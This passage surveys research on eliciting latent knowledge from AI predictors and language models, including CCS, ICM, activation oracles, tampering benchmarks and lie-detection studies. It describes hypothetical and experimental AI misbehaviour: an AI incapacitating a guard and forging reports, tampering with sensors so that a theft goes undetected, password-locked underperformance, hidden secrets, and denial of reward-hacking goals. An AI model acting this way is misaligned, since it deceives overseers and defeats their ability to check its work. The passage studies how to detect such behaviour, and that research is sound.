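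Like the penalty on computation time, this works only if the tests include questions that are hard to answer coherently from the footage but whose answers the predictor has already worked out. The tests also have to cover enough questions, since untested contradictions don't affect the simulator's score.

The predictor's beliefs are also approximate, so an honest translation of them can contain contradictions. Potash found such contradictions in experiments on current language models. A test that requires perfect coherence could therefore penalise honest answers and reward a reporter that leaves the contradictions out.

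The test also has to allow for human error. The owner's expectations about the vault are partly wrong, so requiring answers to match all of them would penalise correct answers. Developers could require less, for instance only that a break-in makes an alarm more likely, or that the probability of an alarm after a break-in is between 20% and 60%. But very loose requirements would let almost any reporter pass.

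### Moving the camera and moving the clock

Consistency checks can also involve changes to the world. Imagine turning the camera slightly to the left. A cat in the room would move across the picture, but a recording of a cat would stay where it was. Let $f'(t, s')$ be the result of making a change $t$ in the predictor's terms, and $f(t, s)$ the same change in human terms. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* considers requiring the translation $c$ to satisfy

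$$c\big(f'(t, s')\big) = f\big(t, c(s')\big)$$

so that it makes no difference whether the change or the translation comes first.

$f'$ is hard to find because the predictor may have no part labelled "the direction of the camera". Developers therefore have to learn which change to its internal state corresponds to turning the camera. The only method Christiano could see was to infer that change from the footage, which is the same indirect method that the human simulator uses.

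The corresponding requirement for moving forward in time has a known flaw in the Game of Life, because a translation can satisfy it by calling every board empty. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* suggests a stranger one that keeps all the information. It describes the whole board as a computer that is calculating the board's next state and is built from patterns whose behaviour people can predict accurately. The human rules then correctly predict what the translation will report next, although no such computer exists on the board.

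### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Collin Burns, Haotian Ye, Dan Klein and Jacob Steinhardt, introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). This is a training method for language models based on the rule that the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should sum to one.

The method puts each question to the model in two versions, one that ends with the answer "yes" ($x^+$) and one that ends with "no" ($x^-$). Developers record the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes, for both versions. They standardise the "yes" activations and the "no" activations separately, to remove the average difference between the two words. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads activations, then gives each version a probability $p$ of being true. Training adjusts the probe, but not the language model, to minimise

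$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could achieve that by always answering 50%, so the second term rewards it for giving one version a probability close to zero.

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | First term | Second term | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
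| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The final probability of "yes" is the average of $p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$. This is 75% in the first row and 25% in the last. The loss is the same for both, so it doesn't determine which side of the classification means "true". Burns and his co-authors suggested settling this by classifying a contradiction such as "X and not X", which should come out as false.

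The tests covered ten datasets, including questions about common sense and the sentiment of reviews. Averaged over five language models, CCS answered 71% of the questions correctly. Asking the models directly gave 67%, after correcting for their general bias toward one answer. CCS also stayed accurate when the prompts led a model to give wrong answers, so the probe was detecting something other than the model's upcoming answer.

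An improvement of four percentage points is modest, but the probe learned without labels. People know the answers to all these questions, though, so a probe would have done just as well if it had found what a well-informed person would say. The results therefore don't distinguish between the intended answerer and the human simulator.

### Prominent features that aren't true

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that arbitrary features satisfy the CCS consistency structure, whether or not they have anything to do with knowledge. The reason is short. Take any property $h$ that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the others, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, and set

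$$p(x^+) = h, \qquad p(x^-) = 1 - h$$

The two probabilities sum to one and the smaller is zero, so the loss is zero. The loss is also zero if $h$ records whether the vault's owner would answer "yes".

The proof shows that such a classifier exists, not that training will find it. The CCS probe is a linear function of the activations, so it can only find features that the model represents linearly. A model may not represent the number of letters this way, but it may well represent what the people in a text believe this way.

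Farquhar and colleagues tested which features the methods find in practice. In one experiment, they added either "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews. The probe was meant to detect whether each review was positive, but it learned to detect which word had been added. In another, the text mentioned what a character called Alice thought of the review, and the probe tracked her opinion. They concluded that existing unsupervised methods find whatever feature of the activations is most prominent.

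Alice is in much the same position as the vault's owner, because her opinion may be false yet just as consistent as the truth. Farquhar and colleagues expect that future unsupervised methods will also have trouble separating a model's knowledge from that of a character it simulates. Their experiments made the competing features unusually prominent, so they don't show how often this confusion occurs with ordinary text. But they show that low loss and confident answers are not evidence that a probe has found the truth. Supervised probes avoid part of this ambiguity, but they need questions with known answers.

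### Labels that predict one another

Later methods use a much more demanding form of coherence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), which searches for a whole set of labels that make sense together. Let $D$ be a set of examples $x_i$ with proposed labels $y_i$. The score is

$$\alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \text{ without example } i\big) - I(D)$$

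where $P_\theta$ is the language model's probability for a label after it has seen all the other labelled examples, $I(D)$ counts the contradictions, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. For example, two different final answers to the same arithmetic problem can't both be correct. The original search starts from a few random labels and adds or changes labels one at a time. It mostly keeps changes that raise the score.

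A version for larger datasets works in rounds.

1. The model labels every example, and the procedure resolves any contradictions in favour of the most probable labels.
2. The procedure splits the examples into groups at random, but keeps examples that could contradict each other in the same group.
3. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups, uses that copy to relabel the group, and resolves contradictions again.
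4. It combines the new labels, trains the model on them, and returns to step 2.

A label that doesn't fit the pattern of the others tends to change in step 3, because the copy that relabels it has learned only from the others.

ICM was tested on judging whether solutions to school mathematics problems are correct, whether answers to questions that invite common misconceptions are true, and which of two chatbot responses is better. On these tasks, it matched training on the correct labels and did better than training on labels from crowdworkers. People are poor at inferring an author's gender from blog posts, getting it right about 60% of the time, while a model trained with ICM was right about 80% of the time.

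The result on common misconceptions is encouraging for the vault's owner, because a model that gave the answers most people believe would have failed many of these questions. But experts have written at length about such misconceptions, so the training text contains both the popular answer and the correct one, often with an explanation of why the popular one is wrong, whereas no such text exists for a theft that nobody has discovered.

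ICM also failed a simple test of whether it could find a concept that wasn't already salient to the model. The correct labels depended on an arbitrary personal preference for poems that mention the sun. ICM did no better than chance, since nothing in the poems indicated that the sun mattered.

### Coherence as a short description

An example with invented numbers shows what mutual prediction can and can't determine. Suppose a model has to label 100 clips from the vault, ten of which show a recording instead of the room. The table compares three ways of labelling them, based on the probability the model gives each label after seeing the other 99.

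| What the labels track | Probability of each label | Total for 100 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the diamond is present | 95% | −7.4 bits |
| Whether the screen shows a diamond | 98% | −2.9 bits |
| Coin tosses | 50% | −100 bits |

The coin-toss labels score more than 90 bits worse than the others, so coherence easily rules them out. The other two sets of labels are only 4.5 bits apart, and the wrong set scores better because the picture on the screen is easier to recognise. No set of labels in the table contains an outright contradiction, so the count $I(D)$ doesn't help. If the model represented the diamond's location more clearly than the picture, the correct labels would score better.

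The total is a negative description length. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) develops this idea into a general theory of ICM, debate and related methods. It defines coherence as the joint likelihood of a model's behaviours, with the pretrained model as the prior. The most coherent behaviour is therefore the one with the shortest description under that prior. Maximising coherence acts as regularisation by favouring simple behaviours among the many that would fit a limited set of labels.

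This is the same comparison of bits as in Christiano's original argument, except that simplicity is now measured under the pretrained model's prior. If the human simulator takes fewer bits to describe under that prior than the intended answerer, maximising coherence favours the human simulator.

One of the theorems shows that self-improvement succeeds when the prior closely approximates the distribution that generates the data. It is reasonable to hope for this in arithmetic, but in the vault example a prior that closely approximates what people write would also reproduce their mistakes.

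### Combining coherence with known answers

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* also points out that these methods are unsupervised only when taken on their own. The full training process combines coherence with labels, which makes it semi-supervised. Christiano had suggested a similar combination in 2021. He imagined a model that has learned to predict both English and French text, and developers who want to ask it in English about French sentences. They can check its answers about grammar and word meanings but can't judge tone. He thought training on questions about grammar and word meanings probably wouldn't be enough to get honest answers about tone, but that it was much more likely to work if training also penalised implausible or inconsistent answers about tone.

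A reader objected that rewarding plausibility tends to produce wrong answers that are plausible and harder to catch. Christiano replied that each check rules out more ways of answering, and that a model has to learn a great deal about what the words mean to stay coherent under many checks. Eventually only a few policies would remain, and the honest one might be the easiest to learn. The reader thought many partly honest policies would survive as well.

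In the vault example, a check is useful if the intended answerer and the human simulator would answer it differently. The predictor can forecast what a guard would report if he walked in and looked at the pedestal. If it gives a 97% probability that he would find the pedestal empty, a reporter that gives a 99.999% probability that the diamond is present contradicts that forecast. Developers can detect the contradiction before any guard goes in.

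A more sophisticated simulator would include the guard's predicted report in the evidence it shows to the simulated owner. It would correctly answer "gone" in this case, but would still be wrong whenever the guard is fooled too. Christiano and colleagues worry most about the case where the vault's AI system incapacitates the guard and writes his report itself. All the forecasts would then support "present", and comparing them with the reporter's answers would reveal nothing.

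Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the idea of comparing the reasons behind predictions, focusing on why the predictions agree with each other. A prediction that the diamond will appear to stay in the vault has a very specific pattern, in which several cameras show matching views from different angles and the diamond keeps its position and appearance over time. One explanation is that the model learned to match reality, where diamonds behave like this. But the trained weights are enough to produce the pattern, so it should also be possible to explain it from the weights alone. That explanation should be different if the model predicts matching views because a forger will fake them.

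## Experiments on reading answers out of trained networks (2022 onwards)

Christiano intended the model that answers questions about French sentences to be a real experiment, and he posted the design in 2021 as *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes*. Bilingual speakers can judge tone, so the experimenters can check how good the model's answers about it are, as long as they keep the speakers' judgments out of training. Some categories of question are harder than others, so Christiano suggested picking one, such as grammar, and comparing a model trained on it with one that wasn't.

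He wanted only three to five categories, although networks usually generalise better from a thousand. People can answer some questions quickly, some with careful thought and some only after a very thorough analysis, and there are others they never get right. Developers therefore have only a few increases in difficulty to learn from before the step to questions whose answers they can't check.

Christiano didn't expect systems like GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, to become human simulators. If honesty carried over to questions about tone, the human simulator would become his main reason for pessimism about generalisation; otherwise, researchers would have failures more ordinary than the human simulator to study first. A model that learned to talk convincing nonsense about tone would challenge the most optimistic views of alignment. Christiano would also be sceptical of anyone who accepted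 such a result but expected future systems to generalise well just because they were smarter.

He put the chance of a strong positive result at about 50%. A reader commenting on *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* put the chance of a negative result at more than 80%. The reader added that a negative result wouldn't count against methods such as amplification, which help people check answers instead of relying on generalisation.

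Christiano's biggest concern about his own design was that training text contains many honest explanations of French sentences and little convincing nonsense about them, so success might not carry over to subjects that no human understands. He thought a better test would use a system that plays StarCraft but has never read about the game.

A model could also get a perfect score on tone by predicting what a fluent French speaker would say. To tell the intended answerer from a human simulator, an experiment needs either training answers that are sometimes wrong in ways the model can predict, or test questions that the simulated people would get wrong. The experimenters also have to know the correct answers.

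### Whether there is a world model to read

All of this assumes that a predictor has a world model. Some of the best-known evidence that a predictor can have one comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or the rules. Using probes, they could then read what was on each square from the network's activations. When they edited the network's representation of the board, its predicted moves changed to fit the edited position.

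Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white did badly at first. Neel Nanda and others later found that the network represented each piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. This is a small ontology mismatch, in which translating into black and white depends on whose turn it is.

A 2025 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues, which closely resembles Flint's example of the planets, had the opposite result. They trained a network on simulated orbits, and it learned to forecast them well. But when they adapted it to predict forces, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravitation. It behaved as if it had learned rules of thumb for particular tasks. A reporter that failed to get the law of gravitation out of this network would not be omitting anything, because the network doesn't seem to contain the law.

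*General agents contain world models* (Jonathan Richens et al., 2025) proves that any agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a world model. An agent's choices are a function of its activations, so the activations have to encode the model too.

An agent's choices can reveal such a model. Suppose an agent will pull a lever 100 times and can choose between two goals, that the door locks at most 60 times or that it locks more than 60. If the agent chooses "more than 60", the experimenter raises the threshold until it switches. An agent that switches at around 70 expects the lever to lock the door about 70% of the time. Repeating this for other actions and outcomes recovers more of the model. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to cases involving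 chance.

The theorem does not cover the vault's predictor, which has no goals and only has to forecast footage. It also does not ensure that people can read the model it proves exists. An agent could have a good model of the vault with no variable that corresponds to the diamond.

### Predicting sensors that someone has tampered with

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) contains the closest experimental match to the SmartVault. In one of its four datasets, the vault is a list in a short Python program and initially contains an object called Diamond. A protector takes one to four actions and a robber takes three to five. The program then measures three things: the greatest shine of anything in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond".

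A language model learns to predict these measurements from the code. The task is to turn this predictor into a classifier that reports whether the diamond is there. In some programs the robber takes the diamond but leaves an equally hard rock, and the protector has already rewritten the functions that report the shine and the description. All three measurements are then positive even though the diamond is gone. Roger and colleagues call this a fake positive, as opposed to a real positive, where the diamond is there and the measurements show it.

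The training data contains 5,000 trusted programs, whose actions are too simple to cause tampering, and 20,000 untrusted ones. Of the untrusted programs, 40% are real positives, 10% are fake positives, 35% have three negative measurements, and 15% have measurements that disagree. The experimenters know where the diamond is in every program, but a detection technique may use only the code, the measurements and which programs are trusted.

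A technique that treats positive measurements as proof of a diamond therefore trains on 2,000 wrong labels. The model can largely learn these mistakes, because it can predict the measurements well from the code. The test compares real positives with fake ones using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen real positive gets a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one. Random guessing gives 0.5. A perfect simulator of the sensors, which take the place of the human in this test, would also get 0.5, because it would predict positive measurements in both cases. A perfect intended answerer would get 1.

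The other datasets have the same structure, with different truths and measurements.

| Dataset | Hidden truth | Measurements | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diamond | Is the diamond in the vault? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
| Stories | Will the AI in the story make its profit target? | What an auditor would find in three checks | The best technique beats the baselines but is far from perfect |
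| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Three features an editor adds if it does | The best technique beats the baselines but falls well short of training on the truth |
| Programs | Is the program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 test cases | No technique beats the baselines |

The most successful technique overall looks for signs of failed tampering. If a measurement of shine suggests that the vault holds a diamond but a measurement of hardness doesn't, somebody has probably interfered. Roger and colleagues train a probe to distinguish programs with conflicting measurements from trusted programs, then apply it to programs where every measurement is positive. They hope that the predictor represents successful tampering and failed tampering in similar ways. In the original vault, it might likewise represent a fake screen that stays intact much as it represents one that rips.

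Another technique, exclusion fine-tuning, is meant to stop the classifier from relying on signs of tampering. The output that predicts whether all measurements are positive is trained without the untrusted programs in which at least one measurement is negative. In those programs, signs of tampering help predict that the measurements will disagree. An output that never trains on them might learn to depend on the diamond instead. The technique worked only on the diamond dataset.

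The paper's results section puts the best techniques well short of a probe trained on the true diamond labels, but its summary table shows them nearly matching it. In *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, a post about the same work, the researchers at Redwood Research conclude that no technique is nearly as reliable as training on the true labels.

The naive training strategy did badly on the stories. Probes trained only on trusted stories scored well below 0.5, meaning they tended to rate fake successes above real ones, although every label they trained on was correct. The trusted stories were written in simple language, while the untrusted ones often involved hacking and forgery even when the AI really did make its profit. The probes had evidently learned some feature that went with real success in the simple stories but with fake success in the more complicated ones.

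Roger and colleagues think measurement tampering may be easier to detect than most hidden knowledge, because failed attempts can leave evidence. But some kinds of tampering might never leave any. Evidence of tampering also doesn't show who was responsible. If a thief attacks the cameras and the vault's AI protects them, the predictor may represent an attempt at tampering even though the diamond is safe.

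The experiments used fixed examples that people or GPT-4 wrote, and nobody trained a system to avoid the detectors. The text and program datasets also contain no examples of failed tampering that leaves strong evidence, which may partly explain the poor results on them.

### Models that make mistakes on cue

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the mistakes into the model itself. They fine-tuned eight language models on each of twelve datasets, producing 96 "quirky" models. A quirky model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice, but makes a systematic mistake when it contains the name Bob. In addition problems, for example, the model with Bob in the prompt accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, such as 312 + 45 = 457.

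The researchers then trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only Alice's prompts, and tested them on the hardest quarter, using only Bob's. A probe could have learned to detect either the correct answer or the answer the model was about to give, since the two are the same for Alice. Testing on Bob's prompts, where they differ, helps show which one the probe learned.

Probes on the middle layers of the network usually detected the correct answer. The results can be read on a scale that runs from a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels, which had an average AUROC of 0.53, to a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts, which had 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, so the share of the gap it recovered was

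$$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$$

or 75% before rounding. When the test questions were no harder than the training questions, it recovered 89%.

Probes on later layers sometimes followed the model's output instead. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as on the best layer. They could choose this layer without looking at Bob's answers. The methods were also sensitive to wording. For one of the models, Mistral 7B, varying the style of the prompts cut the average share recovered from 63% to 41%, although the best method fell only from 87% to 83%.

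A separate detector, trained only on the probes' outputs for Alice's easy questions, distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of 0.95. It can warn developers not to trust the model's answer, but it doesn't give the correct one. This is a simple form of mechanistic anomaly detection.

These results distinguish the truth from the model's output, but not from what a human labeller says. Alice is always right, so a probe that detected her opinion would get the same score as one that detected the truth. In the vault, the labeller is sometimes wrong, and the developers have no one who is always right.

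Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts. These answers contain mistakes that a model can learn. The researchers then tested the probes in Alice's prompts, on questions where she and Bob disagree. The model's output there is correct, but the probes didn't track it, much as Friedl and colleagues' theorem about learnable mistakes would suggest.

#### Weak supervisors and strong students

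In 2023, Collin Burns and others at OpenAI studied a similar question using whole models instead of probes. They fine-tuned strong language models on labels produced by much weaker ones. The strong models usually outperformed their weak supervisors, an effect the researchers called weak-to-strong generalization. So the strong models can't have been copying every mistake in the labels, but they did worse than strong models trained on correct labels.

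This is some evidence against the simplest fear, that a capable model will always imitate whoever labels its data. The supervisors made real mistakes, and the experimenters knew the correct answers. But a weak model's mistakes may be harder to predict than a person's. A language model is trained on a vast amount of human writing, including a lot about the mistakes people make, so it may already contain most of what it needs to imitate a human labeller.

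Data like Mallen's could also provide a small test of the two-head prior. Bob's rule could be the simple labelling process, and Alice's answers could be the complex one. The heads would have to agree on the questions Bob gets right, and the first head would also have to match Alice on the questions he gets wrong. But Alice would need to make some rarer mistakes of her own, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the first head had learned the truth or her opinion.

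### Training a model to read activations

The vault's owner may not know in advance what to ask, so a separate probe for every question is of limited use. Since 2024, researchers have been training language models to take in another model's activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained such models on a broad mixture of tasks. An activation oracle is in effect ARC's reporter, built as a separate network.

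It works as follows.

1. The researchers run the model they want to question (the target) on some text and record its activations.
2. They write a question for the oracle and put one placeholder in front of it for each recorded activation.
3. At each placeholder, they add the recorded activation to the oracle's own activation in an early layer.
4. The oracle processes the rest of the prompt as usual and writes an answer.

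If $\mathbf{h}$ is the oracle's own activation and $\mathbf{v}$ is the recorded one, the oracle continues with

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} + \|\mathbf{h}\| \cdot \frac{\mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

The recorded activation $\mathbf{v}$ keeps its direction but takes on the length of the oracle's own activation $\mathbf{h}$. If $\mathbf{v}$ has length 200 and $\mathbf{h}$ has length 10, the added part has length 10. The researchers can therefore use activations from different layers, or the difference between two activations, without adjusting the scale each time.

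Each oracle starts as a copy of the target, and training adds a small set of extra parameters. The training data has about a million examples of three kinds. Some are questions about the instructions the target received, such as the tone it was told to use. Others are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review is positive or a statement is true. In the rest, the oracle receives activations from a short passage and has to predict up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) that come before or after it. This task needs no human labels, so any collection of text can supply more examples.

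#### Secrets that the text doesn't contain

The main tests use models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) introduced a model that plays Taboo, giving hints about a secret word but never stating it. The word doesn't appear in the model's training data or prompt. Both interpretability methods and ordinary questioning could recover it. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 later Taboo models, each with a different secret word. They asked each model about its secret, recorded its activations while it answered evasively, and passed those activations to the oracle.

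| Test | Activation oracle | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the secret Taboo word | 21% | 4% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| State a hidden instruction that the target received in code | 59% | 52% for the best earlier interpretability method |
| Give a fact about an invented person, open models | About 14% | About 5% for an untrained oracle |

In the last test, the researchers first trained the target model on facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite foods. The prompt then gave only a person's name. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% of the questions about these facts correctly.

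On two of the three secret-keeping tests, the oracles also did at least as well as the best methods that use only the target's inputs and outputs. In another test, an oracle received the difference between a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. It often identified the subject of the new training, such as risky financial advice, about as well as a method that needed tuning for each task. No oracle had trained on activations from a fine-tuned model. Training the oracles on more kinds of data usually improved their results, even when the total number of examples stayed the same.

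The oracles still gave wrong answers most of the time on two of the tests in the table, and a reader can't tell from an answer whether to believe it. Karvonen and colleagues did not train the oracles to express uncertainty, so they often guess. Some of the errors may be due to the target models. Those that had learned about the invented people answered over 80% of open questions correctly, but did little better than chance on yes-or-no questions about the same facts.

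For the vault's owner, the most useful finding is that an oracle can report something an observer could not have worked out. Someone who read only the Taboo model's evasive reply would not know the word, so a simulator of that reader would not produce it either. But the experiments don't show what an oracle would do if its training answers came from people who could be fooled. Karvonen and colleagues knew the truth because they or other researchers had planted every secret, and they didn't put systematic mistakes into the oracle's training answers. Predicting human mistakes would therefore not have helped a human simulator match those answers.

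Training an oracle to predict nearby text from activations could even favour the wrong policy. If nobody discovers a theft, the text that follows will describe an ordinary day, so the oracle would get practice in reporting what people write rather than what happened.

#### Reconstructing the text first

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) discusses a related problem called text inversion. An oracle can reconstruct the target's input text from the activations, then answer from that text instead of reading the target's knowledge. If the text contains the answer, both methods work equally well, so they are hard to tell apart.

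In the vault example, a reporter doing the equivalent of text inversion would be a human simulator, since it would reconstruct the predicted footage and describe what a viewer would see. Tests like Taboo avoid this problem because the secret isn't in the text, but a reporter could answer questions about a review's sentiment by reconstructing the review.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* also finds faults in two of the three original kinds of training data, the conversations about instructions and the prediction of nearby text. It proposes better conversations, more text written by the target, activations from several layers and positions at once, and a stronger signal at the placeholders. These changes are only a partial remedy, and the paper suggests that the largest gains would come from a better task that needs no labels and keeps improving the oracle as the data grows.

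### Making the model itself more honest

Developers can also try to get honest answers from the model without a separate reporter. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, a study done at Anthropic, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) compared many ways of doing this in five settings. They define a lie as a statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone.

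- In one, a prompt gives the model a role and a reason to lie.
- In Harm Pressure, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want to cause harm, although it answers the same questions correctly when they are put neutrally.
- In Password Lock, a model solves mathematics problems well only if the prompt contains a password.
- In Secret Side Constraint, a model follows encrypted instructions but denies knowing about them.
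- In the last, a model has learned to exploit flaws in the system that scores its answers and denies having this goal.

The researchers know the truth in each setting but don't let the techniques use it. For example, a technique may train on true and false statements about other subjects, but not on correct answers to the mathematics problems. The vault owner is in a similar position because she has reliable answers only for cases unlike the ones she cares about.

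The best technique was to fine-tune models to respond honestly to prompts that encourage deception, on subjects unrelated to the tests. This raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%, and adding prompts that encourage honesty raised it to 65%. For detecting lies, asking a model whether its own statement was true gave an average AUROC of 0.82, and asking a version fine-tuned for honesty gave 0.88.

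Probes for truth and attempts to steer the activations towards honesty both did worse than these simpler methods. Mallen and colleagues' probes had worked well on models with one planted mistake, but the probes in this comparison had to carry over from generic true and false statements to very different kinds of lie. At least for models that can already discuss what they know, reading the activations isn't necessarily the better way to find it out.

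#### A model trained to imitate a weaker one

Of the five settings, Password Lock most resembles the human simulator problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was trained to imitate the solutions of Claude Haiku 3.5, a weaker model, without the password and those of the stronger Claude Sonnet 4 with it. Training rewards the model for reproducing Haiku's mistakes, which take the place of a human labeller's. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the model usually solves the problem with the password and does much worse without it.

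General honesty training and prompting both improved the model's answers without the password, even though neither included solutions to the mathematics problems. So a model that has learned to imitate a weaker answerer can sometimes be moved back towards its own best answer. This model is more relevant to the vault than one that only refuses to reveal a secret word.

It is less clear that the wrong solutions were lies. The model might have believed them, or it might have had no settled belief. When the researchers had it continue the conversation as the user, the imagined user pointed out a mistake in 77% of the wrong solutions, but also in 40% of the correct ones. If half of the solutions were wrong, such a complaint would be justified only about two times in three:

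$$\frac{0.77}{0.77 + 0.40} \approx 66\%$$

Asking the model directly whether a solution contained false statements worked better, with an AUROC of 0.87.

The setting is also easier than the vault because the model had already learned to give good solutions, both in its earlier training and with the password, so honesty training only had to bring back that ability. A reporter for the vault might never have learned to translate the predictor's variables into statements about the diamond, in which case a general habit of honesty couldn't supply the translation.

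#### A second persona inside the model

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an alternate persona within the target model to act as the reporter. The persona can draw on the model's internal states directly, whereas a separate decoder reads recorded activations. The paper cites earlier findings that models explain their own computations better than other models can. But in Wang and colleagues' comparison, fine-tuning models to have an alternate honest personality did worse than ordinary honesty training and prompting, so direct access does not guarantee better answers.

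An internal persona can also draw on the target's model of people as easily as on its model of the world, the arrangement that worried Christiano in 2021.
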